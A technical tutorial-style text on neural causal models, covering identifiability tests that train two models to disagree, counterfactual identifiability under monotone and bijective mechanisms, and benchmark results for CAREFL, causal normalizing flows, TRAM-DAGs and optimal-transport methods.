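When variables have hidden common causes, only some interventional queries have a single answer. Counterfactual queries can lack one even without hidden common causes. In 2021, Xia and colleagues proposed testing whether a query has a single answer by training two neural models on the same data and trying to make their answers to the query differ.

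### Networks that follow a graph

An NCM has a feedforward network for each variable and draws its noise from a uniform distribution. Using uniform noise is no real restriction, because a network can transform it into other distributions. The variables must have finitely many possible values.

In a graph-constrained NCM, the causal graph determines the inputs of each network. A network receives the direct causes of its variable and at least one noise term. Variables share a noise term if the graph marks every pair of them as having a hidden common cause. In the version of the diet example with sodium records, diet affects blood pressure only through sodium, and something hidden affects both diet and blood pressure. The networks are

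Diet := f_D(U1)

Sodium := f_S(Diet, U2)

Blood pressure := f_B(Sodium, U1)

The shared term U1 stands for the hidden cause. The analyst doesn't have to know what it is or how strong its effects are.

Every NCM built in this way satisfies all the equations between distributions that the graph implies. For example, an NCM built on a graph without a hidden common cause could not reproduce the data scientist's slot-machine model, because it gives the customer's choice and the payout separate noise terms. But for every SCM with any given graph, some NCM built on that graph gives the same answers. Xia and colleagues proved this for level 2 in 2021 and extended it to level 3 in 2022.

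### The search for two models that disagree

The algorithm has three steps.

1. Build two copies of the NCM from the graph, with different starting parameters.
2. Train both copies to reproduce the data, while pushing the answer to the query as high as possible in one and as low as possible in the other.
3. Compare the answers. If they are equal, the query is identifiable and this is its answer. If they differ, the two copies show that the graph and the data allow more than one answer.

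Suppose the query is a probability, and q is the value that a copy currently gives for it. In the 2021 version, training minimizes

−(average log-probability of the data) − λ log q, in the copy with the high answer

−(average log-probability of the data) − λ log(1 − q), in the copy with the low answer

The weight λ falls from 1 to 0.001 during training, so the copies move towards extreme answers at first and by the end are trained almost entirely to fit the data.

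Two copies are enough because one gives the maximum answer and the other gives the minimum among all models that fit the data. If these are equal, every model that fits the data gives the same answer.

### One query with a single answer and one without

The query in the diet example is how many people would have high blood pressure if everyone ate a lot of vegetables. When sodium is recorded, the data are as follows.

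| Diet | Sodium | Share of all people | High blood pressure within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few vegetables | Low | 11% | 54% |
| Few vegetables | High | 33% | 75% |
| Many vegetables | Low | 42% | 25% |
| Many vegetables | High | 14% | 75% |

In this graph, the hidden cause can influence sodium only through diet. Sodium is therefore unrelated to the hidden cause among people on the same diet, so we can find sodium's effect by comparing those with low and high sodium. About 44% of people eat few vegetables and 56% eat many. If everyone had low sodium, the share with high blood pressure would be 0.44 × 54% + 0.56 × 25%, or about 37.5%. If everyone had high sodium, it would be 75%.

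Diet and sodium have no hidden common cause, so if everyone ate a lot of vegetables, three quarters of people would have low sodium, the same share as among people who already eat that way. The answer is 0.75 × 37.5% + 0.25 × 75% = 46.9%.

The calculation uses only the graph and the numbers in the table, and both copies have to match these. Both must therefore give 46.9%, however hard training pushes their answers apart. They don't have to learn the true mechanisms to do this. Xia and colleagues constructed an NCM in which blood pressure has no noise term of its own, although it has one in the true SCM, and the answer was still 46.9%.

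Without the sodium records, the graph has an arrow from diet to blood pressure and a hidden common cause of the two. The copies then give the two extremes worked out earlier, 65% and 21%, so the algorithm returns "FAIL" instead of a number. The two values are still useful because they are the highest and lowest answers consistent with the graph and data. For a yes-or-no outcome, formulas can also give such limits directly.

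The 2022 version handles level 3 queries and accepts any combination of observational and experimental data. The choice of data can change whether a query has a single answer. In the drug example, if the records show only treatment and survival, the chance that an untreated patient would have survived with the drug could be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding trial results fixes it at about 5%, so two copies of the model trained on both datasets should both give roughly that answer.

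If U is a fair coin flip, no experiment can distinguish the rule Y := U from the rule Y := X xor U. But the rules give different answers when we observe X=0 and Y=0 and ask what Y would have been had X been 1. Y would still be 0 under the first rule and would be 1 under the second. The two copies of the model would therefore end at 0 and 1 for the probability that Y would have been 1.

### What the theorems guarantee

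Analysts can also settle such questions symbolically with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for using the graph to rewrite an expression that contains do() until only ordinary probabilities remain. For the sodium graph, these rules produce the formula behind the calculation above. Xia and colleagues proved that a level 2 query is identifiable among graph-constrained NCMs exactly when it is identifiable among all SCMs with that graph, so the neural and symbolic approaches agree in principle. They proved the same for level 3 in 2022.

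Both papers call the algorithm sound and complete. "Sound" means that any number it returns is correct, and "complete" means that it returns a number whenever the query is identifiable. These guarantees assume the right graph, exact knowledge of the data's distribution, a nonzero probability for every combination of values, and training that finds the true maximum and minimum. The algorithm does not test the graph, so if the graph is wrong, both copies can give the same wrong answer.

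The networks must also be flexible enough, or the test can give a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues give an example of a simpler class of models, in which the outcome either equals the treatment or is its opposite, depending on a hidden switch. The data determine how often the switch is on, so all models in this class that fit the data give the same answer. For the diet data without sodium records, the algorithm would report 34% as the single answer, although the true value is 47%. Networks that are too small could cause the same mistake.

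### How well the method worked in tests

Xia and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data, where they knew which queries were identifiable.

| | 2021 tests | 2022 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Average effect | Average effect, effect of treatment on the treated, and two direct effects |
| Settings | 8 graphs | 4 graphs, 4 queries and 2 combinations of data, making 32 |
| Random SCMs per setting | 20 | 20 |
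| Cases per SCM | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Largest variable | One yes-or-no value | 16 yes-or-no values |
| Largest gap accepted as zero | 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing time, including tests of accuracy | About 450 GPU-hours | About 10,000 GPU-hours |

In the 2021 experiments, the average effect was identifiable in four of the graphs, including one like the sodium example, but not in the other four, including one like the diet example without sodium. The gap between the copies slowly shrank towards zero in the identifiable graphs, and most gaps ended below 0.03. In the other graphs it grew quickly, and most gaps stayed above 0.03. For two of these graphs, the test's answer was correct in every trial throughout training.

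The researchers then tested how accurate the answers were in the identifiable graphs, using samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 cases. They compared the NCM with an ordinary generative model that treated P(y | do(x)) as if it were P(y | x). Both models matched the data better as the sample grew, but the ordinary one got the effect wrong in three of the four graphs. In the fourth, the two probabilities are equal. The NCM was about as accurate as WERM, which estimates the effect without modelling the whole system.

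The 2021 version computes the probability of every combination of values, which soon becomes impractical because a variable made up of 16 yes-or-no values already has 65,536 combinations. Xia and colleagues therefore trained the 2022 version adversarially, like a GAN, with the NCM as the generator. For counterfactual queries, this version performs abduction by sampling noise terms and keeping only those that reproduce the evidence.

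The adversarial version classified queries more accurately on average. The older version was slightly better on identifiable queries but much worse on non-identifiable ones, apparently because it tended to call everything identifiable. Wrongly calling a query identifiable is the more dangerous mistake, because the user then gets a definite number that the data do not support. The adversarial version's average error in estimating identifiable queries fell below 0.05 in most settings once it had enough data, and it remained accurate with the 16-value variable.

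These tests favoured the method in one respect, because the algorithm always received the correct graph. Each graph also had only a few variables. The 16 values all belonged to one variable, so the results show that the method can handle a large variable, but they do not show whether it can handle a graph with many variables.

### Why a gap is hard to interpret

With real data, the two answers will almost never be exactly equal. A gap of 0.04 could mean that the query has a range of possible answers, or that training stopped before the two answers converged. The answers may also end up close only because training failed to find the extreme models, and the output would not distinguish this from a query with a single answer.

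The threshold for an acceptable gap is partly arbitrary. Xia and colleagues suggest choosing it by running the method on simulated problems whose status is known, but a threshold that works for those problems may not suit a different one. Some queries have more than one possible answer, but only within a narrow range. If only 3% of people ate few vegetables, the range in the diet example without sodium would be three percentage points wide. A threshold of 0.05 would then classify the query as identifiable. This would be wrong in theory but mostly harmless, because any answer in the range would be off by at most three points.

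Xia and colleagues trained each pair of copies four times and accepted a query as identifiable only if the average gap plus 1.65 standard errors was below the threshold. They describe this as a test with 95% confidence. But all four runs used the same data and differed only in their random starting parameters, so the test measures how much training varies, not how much the sample differs from the population. If the sample was unrepresentative, both copies could converge on a value several points off.

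Small samples also leave some combinations of values unobserved, and the guarantee does not cover those combinations. In the tests with the 16-value variable, 10,000 cases could not include all 65,536 combinations. Xia and colleagues note that some queries counted as identifiable may therefore have been unidentifiable, which would make the measured accuracy too low.

For many queries, a symbolic algorithm can determine from the graph whether there is a single answer, without these problems. The NCM is then most useful for calculating that answer, especially at level 3, where few general estimation methods exist. When there is no single answer, training the two copies still gives an idea of how wide the range of possible answers is.

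### Identifiability as a search for an estimate

A query can have a single answer in theory and still be hopeless to estimate from 100 cases. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, therefore ask whether a particular search can find a good enough estimator. The analyst chooses a prior (a probability distribution over SCMs), a family of estimators, a sample size, a tolerance ε and an acceptable failure rate δ. The query is computationally identifiable if some estimator φ in the family satisfies

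P(|true answer − φ(data)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over SCMs drawn from the prior and datasets drawn from those SCMs. To look for an estimator, Bynum and colleagues train a neural network on many simulated datasets for which they know the true answer. Unlike an NCM, this network estimates the answer from the data without modelling the mechanisms.

In one experiment, the effect of a treatment depended on a recorded variable X and an unrecorded variable U. With 100 cases per dataset, the network could use ordinary data to estimate the average effect for people with a given value of X. It could estimate individual effects only when the data included counterfactual pairs, which show the same simulated person with and without treatment. Such pairs hardly ever exist outside a simulation, so the network is unlikely to be able to estimate individual effects in practice.

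The approach can also compare different kinds of data. In an experiment with a hidden common cause, adding some trial data to observational records improved the estimates. Trial data alone gave worse estimates than the records alone, because the range of treatments in the trial differed from that in the target population.

A negative finding may result from a poor search. With counterfactual pairs and a noisy outcome, one network design explained 89% of the variation in individual effects and another only 47%. Increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 cases sometimes made the estimates of individual effects much worse. The larger datasets contained at least as much information, so the network or its training must have caused the decline.

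A positive result may come from the prior rather than the data. Suppose that 95% of the SCMs in a prior follow the coin rule Y := U and the rest follow Y := X xor U. For the case with X=0 and Y=0, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns 0 is right 95% of the time. The query is therefore computationally identifiable with δ = 0.05. The NCM algorithm would still report failure, because its result does not depend on which models the analyst considers likely.

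### The theorems cover only finite-valued variables

Both NCM papers state theorems for "any SCM", but their introductory definitions restrict the variables to finitely many values. Readers can easily miss this restriction and assume the results also cover continuous variables.

The proofs depend on the restriction because, when variables have finitely many values, a mechanism can respond to its causes in only finitely many ways, and a network can assign part of its noise to each one, as in the diet example. A continuous outcome can respond to its causes in infinitely many ways, so the same construction does not work. Xia and colleagues suggest adapting NCMs to continuous data with components such as normalizing flows, but the proofs do not cover these adapted models.

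In *Consistency of Neural Causal Partial Identification*, Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the limits found by neural models approach the true ones as the sample grows, for continuous as well as categorical variables. One important condition restricts how steeply the networks' outputs can change with their inputs, and they gave an example in which the method can fail without it.

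In the fertiliser example, suppose the farmer has no records of soil quality and the graph allows for a hidden common cause. For any number b, a model of the form Y := bX + W can fit the data exactly if W has the right correlation with X. The model's answer to E[Y | do(X=1)] is b, so training could push the two copies' answers apart indefinitely. A limit on steepness would prevent this, but the range of answers would then depend on the limit the analyst chose.

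## Counterfactual answers for continuous variables

In the fertiliser example, abduction gave one exact value for the noise in the harvest. In the drug example, it gave only probabilities. The difference comes from the mechanisms. The harvest follows Y := 2X + 3Z + U_Y, so once X and Z are fixed, every value of U_Y gives a different harvest, and we can solve for the noise:

U_Y = Y − 2X − 3Z

In the drug example, a patient with natural resistance and one without it can have the same treatment and outcome, so the records don't determine whether a patient has resistance.

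A mechanism is bijective if, once the causes are fixed, each noise value gives a different outcome and each outcome comes from one noise value. Abduction then means evaluating the mechanism's inverse. This suits continuous variables, because a continuous outcome has enough possible values to match every value of a continuous noise term, while a yes-or-no outcome has only two.

If there are no hidden common causes, the mechanisms upstream of an intervention don't have to be bijective, because the intervention leaves those variables at their recorded values. The mechanism of the variable being set can also have any form, because the intervention replaces it. A yes-or-no treatment is therefore not a problem if everything it affects is continuous.

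Exact abduction gives a definite answer, but that answer may be wrong. A trained network might have a bijective mechanism, fit the data perfectly and still respond to its noise term differently from the real system. Ensuring that all models that fit the data give the same counterfactual answer requires a further condition.

### A case keeps its rank

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah gave such a condition in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023). It is similar to one that other researchers published in 2020. Let Y := f(X, U), where X stands for all the direct causes of Y. The theorem makes two assumptions.

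1. U is independent of X, which means that X and Y have no hidden common cause.
2. f is strictly monotone in U, and in the same direction for every value of X. Either more noise always raises Y, or more noise always lowers it.

The joint distribution of X and Y then determines what Y would have been in any observed case if X had been different.

The second assumption could be read as allowing the direction to change with X, but a counterexample in the paper's appendix shows that the theorem would then be false. Chen and Du explicitly require that the direction not change with X.

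The proof uses ranks. Let F(y | x) be the share of cases with X=x whose outcome is at most y. Take a case with causes x, noise u and outcome y, and suppose f rises with U.

1. Among cases with X=x, those with an outcome of at most y are exactly those with noise of at most u. So F(y | x) = P(U ≤ u | X=x).
2. U is independent of X, so this equals P(U ≤ u), whatever x is.
3. Changing the causes to x′ leaves u as it was. If y′ is the new outcome, the same reasoning gives F(y′ | x′) = P(U ≤ u).

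The two ranks are therefore equal, and

y′ = F⁻¹(F(y | x) | x′)

where F⁻¹(r | x′) is the outcome with rank r among cases with X=x′. If f falls with U, a high noise value gives a low rank, but it does so both before and after the change, so the formula is the same.

The formula uses only the distribution of outcomes for each value of the causes, which observational data can supply. It does not contain f or U, so any two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data must give the same answer.

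For example, suppose a field has Z=1, X=1 and Y=6. Harvests on fields with that soil and that much fertiliser are normally distributed with mean 5 and variance 1, so a harvest of 6 is one standard deviation above the mean and beats about 84% of them. With X=0 the mean is 3, and the harvest that beats 84% of fields is 4. Abduction gave the same answer earlier, but this time we didn't need the equation for the harvest.

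The data do not determine the scale on which the noise is measured. The field's noise was 1 on a normal scale, but it would be 0.84 on a scale of ranks and about 1.67 on a standard logistic scale. All three models predict a harvest of 4. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues proved that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when a single conversion between their noise scales works for every value of the causes.

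Chen and Du extended the result from single outcomes to all of level 3. Suppose every mechanism is monotone in a fixed direction, there are no hidden common causes, and the observational distribution has positive density everywhere. Then that distribution and a correct causal order determine the answer to every counterfactual query, including queries about several imagined worlds at once. An order is enough because the data show which earlier variables affect each later one.

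### The CAREFL benchmark

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, introduced CAREFL, an early neural causal model built from a normalizing flow. Because a flow is reversible, running it backwards performs abduction. They tested it on a system with four variables, in which X1 and X2 have no causes and

X3 := X1 + 0.5 × X2³ + U3

X4 := −X2 + 0.5 × X1² + U4

Khemakhem and colleagues describe the two coefficients only as random. The value 0.5 comes from Sick and Dürr, who repeated the test with their TRAM-DAG.

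The observed case is X1=2.00, X2=1.50, X3=0.81 and X4=−0.28. Abduction gives

U3 = 0.81 − 2 − 0.5 × 3.375 = −2.8775

U4 = −0.28 + 1.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.78

In the first query, if X2 had been 0, X3 would have been 2 + 0 − 2.8775 = −0.8775. In the second, if X1 had been 0, X4 would have been −1.5 + 0 − 0.78 = −2.28.

At level 2, X3 averages 0 over all cases after do(X2=0), and 2 over cases with X1=2. The counterfactual is much lower because this case has an unusually low U3. With the noise distribution that Sick and Dürr give, fewer than 1% of cases have a U3 that low, so the training data would contain few similar cases.

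Both papers plot the predictions against the true curves, −0.8775 + 0.5 × X2³ and −2.28 + 0.5 × X1², for values of the changed variable from −3 to 3. CAREFL's predictions were close to the truth. Sick and Dürr report that the TRAM-DAG's predictions were also close, and slightly better than CAREFL's.

This is weak evidence for ranking the two models. Neither paper gives error figures, the test uses a single observed case, and Sick and Dürr compared their results with CAREFL's published plot. The system is also easy for both models, because its noise is additive and both interventions are on variables without causes. According to Javaloy and colleagues, CAREFL's original method for interventions worked only on such variables.

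### Simple forms of mechanism

Three kinds of mechanism that researchers had long used are bijective and monotone. In each of them, a short formula recovers the noise.

| Model | Mechanism | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Y := g(PA) + U | Y − g(PA) |
| Location-scale | Y := m(PA) + s(PA) × U, with s always positive | (Y − m(PA)) / s(PA) |
| Post-nonlinear | Y := k(g(PA) + U), with k invertible | k⁻¹(Y) − g(PA) |

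The harvest equation is additive, so changing the causes from one set of values to another shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the noise. A location-scale model also lets the causes change how much the noise affects the outcome. Suppose that harvests average 10 with a standard deviation of 1 without a new fertiliser, and 14 with a standard deviation of 3 with it. A fertilised field that yielded 20 is two standard deviations above average, so it would have yielded 12 without the fertiliser, which therefore added 8. A fertilised field that yielded 8 is two standard deviations below average, so it would also have yielded 8 without the fertiliser, which therefore added nothing. In an additive model with the same averages, the fertiliser would have added 4 to each field's yield.

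A post-nonlinear model adds the noise to the causes' effect, then passes the sum through another function, k. If k is the exponential function, for example, the noise multiplies the outcome instead of adding to it.

CAREFL is a location-scale model in which neural networks calculate m and s. It can therefore represent complicated effects of the causes on the average and the spread, but it cannot make the shape of the noise distribution depend on the causes.

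### Causal normalizing flows

In 2023, Javaloy and colleagues generalized this approach with a flow that can use any monotone transformation. They relied on a theorem by Xi and Bloem-Reddy, which implies that if two causal models of this kind have the same causal order, independent noise terms and the same observational distribution, they differ only in the scale of each noise term. By the argument above, they then give the same counterfactuals.

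One design decision was whether the network should calculate the data from the noise or the noise from the data. Their example is a chain:

X1 := U1

X2 := 2 × X1 + U2

X3 := 3 × X2 + U3

The formula for X3 in terms of noise alone is 6 × U1 + 3 × U2 + U3, which doesn't show that X1 affects X3 only through X2. The formula for U3 in terms of the observed variables is X3 − 3 × X2, which includes only X3 and its direct cause, X2. A network that calculates noise from data therefore needs only one layer to follow the causal graph exactly. In tests on a chain of four variables, this design did best at fitting observations, estimating average effects and predicting counterfactuals.

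A flow like this has no separate function for X that a user could replace with a constant, so Javaloy and colleagues intervene by changing the noise. In the fertiliser example, the field with Z=1 and X=1 had U_X=0. To set X to 0, the method finds the noise value that would have produced X=0 on this soil, which is U_X=−1. It leaves U_Y at 1 and runs the flow forwards, which gives Y = 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. This works because U_X affects the other variables only through X. The method can only set X to values that the original mechanism could have produced, so it could not evaluate a dose that no doctor would ever give.

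Javaloy and colleagues compared their flow with CAREFL and VACA on three simulated systems, and used their own intervention method for CAREFL. The table shows the typical size of the counterfactual errors.

| System | Causal normalizing flow | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, every pair linked | 0.13 | 0.17 | 4.19 |
| Four variables, with Simpson's paradox | 0.12 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
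| Nine variables, in two chains | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The flow and CAREFL fitted the observations equally well in all three systems. The flow had the full causal graph, while CAREFL had only the causal order and had to learn from the data which arrows were missing. The order is enough in theory, but the graph seems to help when data are limited, most clearly in the nine-variable system, where many arrows are missing.

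### Continuous TRAM-DAGs

For each continuous variable, a TRAM-DAG uses an increasing function h that, given the variable's causes, turns its value into noise. Abduction computes this noise, u = h(x | causes), for each variable. Prediction then goes through the variables downstream of the intervention in causal order and finds, for each one, the value x′ that satisfies h(x′ | new causes) = u.

Sick and Dürr consider TRAM-DAGs with only continuous variables and no hidden common causes. They show that if such a model reproduces the observational distribution of an SCM with continuous variables, it also gives the same interventional and counterfactual answers as that SCM. To prove this, they note that h always increases and then apply the lemma behind the theorem on ranks.

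But the lemma requires monotone mechanisms in both models, and the proposition doesn't require them in the true SCM. Without that condition, the proposition is false for counterfactuals (level 3). The missing condition is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect the fit. As Sick and Dürr point out, an increasing h can reproduce any continuous distribution, so even if the true mechanisms are not monotone, a TRAM-DAG can match the observations and every intervention, but its counterfactuals would be wrong.

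### Deep SCMs and graph autoencoders

Two earlier designs perform part of their abduction approximately. The deep SCM that Pawlowski and colleagues applied to brain scans in 2020 uses flows for single numbers such as age, and abduction is exact for these. For the scan itself, part of the noise is a compressed code that describes the person's anatomy. A trained network, called an encoder, estimates a probability distribution over the codes that could have produced the scan. The model draws a code from this distribution and then calculates the remaining noise exactly. The quality of the counterfactual image therefore depends on how good the encoder's estimate is.

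VACA, a graph autoencoder from 2021, uses an encoder to estimate the hidden codes for all its variables. According to Sick and Dürr, the model can answer counterfactual queries only if its encoder has no hidden layers, which limits what it can represent.

In the comparison with the causal normalizing flow, VACA fitted the observations much worse than the other two models. Its large errors therefore can't be used to measure the effect of approximate abduction, because a model with the wrong distributions would give wrong counterfactuals even with exact abduction.

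Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues instead criticized both designs because their developers had not examined whether the resulting counterfactuals were identifiable. The theorem on ranks cannot settle this for images because it applies only to outcomes that are single numbers.

### When causes and noise are related

The theorem on ranks assumes no hidden common causes, but Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also proved versions for two cases where the noise and the causes are related.

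In the first situation, the data include an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects Y only through X. The mechanism must again be monotone. The instrument and X must each have finitely many values, and the instrument must have at least as many values as X and influence X strongly. In the second situation, a recorded variable Z explains all of the dependence between X and the noise. The mechanisms must be smooth but need not be monotone, and Z must influence the noise strongly enough.

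Researchers have tried these methods on video streaming. A video player repeatedly chooses a bitrate, which is the amount of data it requests for each second of video. Download speed depends on this choice and on the capacity of the slowest link in the network, which nobody records. To evaluate a new program for choosing bitrates, engineers need to know how fast past downloads would have been with other choices. This is a level 3 query in which the noise term is the link's capacity. Monotonicity is a well-founded assumption here because more capacity means a faster download at any bitrate.

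Standard simulators replay the recorded speeds as if the bitrate had no effect on them. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues measured their method's errors as a percentage of the error this assumption causes. They used data from a simulator that could also supply the true counterfactuals.

| What chose the bitrate | Squared error, relative to the standard method |
|---|---|
| Chance | 4.1% |
| One of ten programs, assigned at random | 10.0% |
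| A program that considers only how much video is in the player's buffer | 10.4% |
| One of two such programs, assigned at random | 6.4% |

In the second row, the program is the instrument, and in the third, the amount of buffered video serves as Z. The third result varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. All four methods removed most of the error, but the simulator satisfied the monotonicity assumption, so the experiment did not test what happens when the assumption fails.

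### Which assumptions the data can test

For a model trained on observational data without an instrument, an exact counterfactual depends on five conditions.

| Condition | Can data test it? |
|---|---|
| The model fits the observed distribution | Yes, by comparison with data held out from training |
| There are enough cases with causes like the imagined ones | Yes, by looking for similar cases |
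| The causal order is correct | Only in part |
| There are no hidden common causes | Not in general from observations, but a trial can reveal some violations |
| Every mechanism the query depends on is monotone in a fixed direction | Not in general, even with unlimited experiments |

The causal order is hard to test because a flexible monotone model can fit two related variables equally well in either direction. Khemakhem and colleagues restricted CAREFL to location-scale mechanisms partly for this reason, since a restricted model often fits better in the true direction. CAREFL identified the correct direction for 73% of 108 real pairs with known directions, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to replace knowledge of the subject.

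Testing whether the recovered noise is independent of the recorded causes cannot reveal a hidden common cause if the model is flexible enough. The rank F(y | x) has the same uniform distribution for every x, whatever process produced the data, so a well-trained flexible model always finds noise that is independent of the causes. The test can still expose a badly trained model because, as Javaloy and colleagues note, ordinary training does not check for this independence.

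For example, if the fertiliser data lack soil records, the model Y := 3.5X + W, with noise W independent of X, fits them perfectly. For the field with X=1 and Y=6, abduction gives W = 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, so the model predicts that the field would have yielded 2.5 without the extra fertiliser, but the true answer is 4. The model's output gives no sign of the error, because the abduction is exact and the prediction is a single number. A trial would expose the error by showing an average effect of 2 instead of 3.5.

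A trial would not show whether monotonicity holds, because it measures how harvests are distributed with and without fertiliser, but not where a particular field would fall in the other distribution. Suppose that, among fields with Z=1, the true function were 5 + U_Y with the extra unit of fertiliser and 3 − U_Y without it. Normal noise is symmetric, so every trial would give the same results as before, but the field that yielded 6 would have yielded 2 without the extra unit instead of 4.

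The simpler forms of mechanism have some testable consequences. If harvests vary more on fertilised fields than on unfertilised ones with the same soil, an additive model must be wrong. But data that fit an additive model do not prove that fields keep their ranks, as the example with 3 − U_Y shows.

The case for monotonicity therefore has to come from knowledge of what the noise represents. The case is strong when the noise is the capacity of a network link, but weaker when the noise combines many influences, such as drainage, pests and soil chemistry, because some of these might help a fertilised field and harm an unfertilised one.

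## Where counterfactual answers fail for continuous variables

A bijective mechanism gives a definite counterfactual, but the data may not determine which one. Let X be a yes-or-no treatment, let U be standard normal noise that is independent of X, and compare two rules that resemble the coin rules Y := U and Y := X xor U:

Plain rule: Y := U

Flip rule: Y := (1 − 2X) × U

Let U be standard normal and independent of X. The plain rule sets Y=U, while the flip rule sets Y=U when X=0 and Y=−U when X=1. Both rules are bijective in U for each value of X. Since U and −U have the same distribution, Y is standard normal under both rules for either value of X, whether we observe X or set it. The rules therefore give the same answers to observational and interventional queries, but not to all counterfactual ones. For an untreated case (X=0) with Y=1.5, abduction gives U=1.5 under both rules. With treatment,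 Y would have been 1.5 under the plain rule and −1.5 under the flip rule.

The same problem arises for any continuous outcome, not only with the symmetric noise in the example. A rival model can reverse the ranks of cases at some values of the cause without changing the distribution of outcomes at any value. In that model, a case that ranks above 84% of others at one value ranks above only 16% at another. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) give a version with uniform noise between 0 and 1 in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*.

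Fewer such rivals are possible when the cause is continuous. Suppose one noise value gives a higher outcome than another at a low dose. If the mechanism changes smoothly with the dose, the order can reverse at a higher dose only if the two outcomes are equal somewhere in between, and there the mechanism would not be bijective. A reversal therefore requires either a sudden jump or a dose at which the noise has no effect, and the data would show outcomes bunching together near such a dose. So a fixed direction is a fairly mild assumption for a single outcome that responds smoothly to a dose, but smoothness does not help justify it for a yes-or-no treatment.

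### Outcomes with several parts

Smoothness no longer helps when the outcome has more than one dimension. Two independent standard normal noise values give a point in a plane, and many such points form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud about its centre doesn't change its distribution. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman use this to build a rival model for practically any model with such noise. The rival keeps the original mechanism for some values of the causes, and for the others it rotates the noise before applying the mechanism. This leaves every distribution that the data could reveal unchanged.

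Suppose grain and straw yields are measured as deviations from their averages without fertiliser, and that an unfertilised field's yields are independent standard normal noise terms, U1 and U2. Fertiliser raises both averages by 10. One model adds 10 to each noise term. A second model first rotates the noise by 90 degrees, from (U1, U2) to (−U2, U1), and then adds 10 to each. For an unfertilised field with 2 units of grain and 0 of straw, the first model predicts 12 and 10 with fertiliser, and the second predicts 10 and 12. Other angles give every other point on a circle of radius 2 around (10, 10). The angle could also grow gradually with the dose, so requiring a smooth mechanism does not exclude these models.

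The same argument applies to images, whose noise has many dimensions. Two models could fit brain scans from people of every age equally well and still make different predictions about how one person's brain would look at a different age.

Researchers often judge such images by three properties. Changing nothing should leave the image as it was (composition), a changed image should show the intended attribute (effectiveness), and undoing the change should restore the original (reversibility). Both models of grain and straw pass all three tests perfectly. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, use these tests but warn that good scores do not imply that the counterfactuals are identifiable.

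### Putting the parts in order

Chen and Du start from a single conversion between the noise scales of one mechanism and extend the idea to a whole model. They call two models exogenously isomorphic if such conversions turn all the noise distributions and mechanisms of one model into those of the other. The models then agree on every level 3 query. No such conversion turns the plain rule into the flip rule, because it would have to leave U unchanged when X=0 and change its sign when X=1, and a fixed conversion can't depend on X.

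This is the goal, but an analyst still needs an assumption that guarantees it. Chen and Du use triangular monotone mechanisms, which order the parts of an outcome so that part 1 depends only on noise value 1, part 2 on noise values 1 and 2, and so on. Each part must also always rise, or always fall, with its own noise value. This excludes the quarter turn, which makes grain depend on U2 alone. The data then determine all level 3 answers, under the same further conditions as for single-number variables.

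The order of the parts affects those answers. Suppose a different fertiliser leaves the averages and variances of grain and straw unchanged but gives them a correlation of 0.6. The unfertilised field again has 2 units of grain and 0 of straw. If grain comes first, it keeps its rank and stays at 2, and straw becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2. If straw comes first, it stays at 0, and grain becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Both models fit all the data. Knowledge of how plants grow might justify one order, but the pixels of an image have no natural order.

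Chen and Du trained models on 50 simulated systems with three to eight variables, then dropped one assumption at a time. In one of their designs, the average counterfactual error was 0.46 with all the assumptions in place. It rose to 0.79 with the causal order reversed, to 0.67 without the triangular form, and to 0.53 when the noise terms could depend on each other. The last increase could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap. The simulated systems satisfied the assumptions, so these results don't show how often real systems do.

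### Moving the noise as little as possible

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a condition that does not depend on an arbitrary order, and they took it from optimal transport. This branch of mathematics studies how to turn one distribution into another while minimizing a chosen quantity, here the average squared distance that points move. Yann Brenier proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is exactly one way to do this. The new assumption is that each mechanism turns noise into outcomes in that way. This excludes the quarter turn, which moves points further than necessary.

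The method is called "dynamic" because it moves the points gradually, using a neural network that gives their velocity at each moment. Abduction runs the movement backwards to find the noise, and prediction runs it forwards with the new causes.

For the fertiliser that makes grain and straw correlated, the cheapest map gives yet another answer.

| Assumption about the mechanism | Grain with fertiliser | Straw with fertiliser |
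|---|---|---|
| Triangular, grain first | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Triangular, straw first | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Cheapest map from standard normal noise | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| Cheapest map, with the standard deviation of U1 doubled | 1.96 | 0.84 |

All four models fit the same observations and trials. The bottom two rows differ only in the scale of one noise value, which would make no difference in a triangular model. The main theorem of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by assuming noise that is uniform on a cube, and it guarantees a unique answer for that choice. They also show that a unique optimal transport map connects any two noise distributions, but the table shows that the counterfactuals can still differ. In several dimensions, their claim that the method preserves ranks needs an extra condition, which they state only in an appendix.

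The optimal transport model was tested on a task that Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues invented. Each case is an ellipse described by two noise values. The cause is an angle, and the outcome is the position of the point at that angle. Given one point, the model has to predict the rest of the ellipse. When the angle was independent of the ellipse, the original network failed, with an average error of 607%, while the optimal transport model's error was 0.76%.

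The same kind of flow trained without optimal transport had an error of only 2.3%, so most of that improvement came from something else. Optimal transport mattered more when the program computed the movement in two steps, where it cut the error from 34% to 1.1%. The task is also easy, because in the original version the angle only multiplies each noise value by a positive number, so a triangular monotone model could represent the mechanism with either order.

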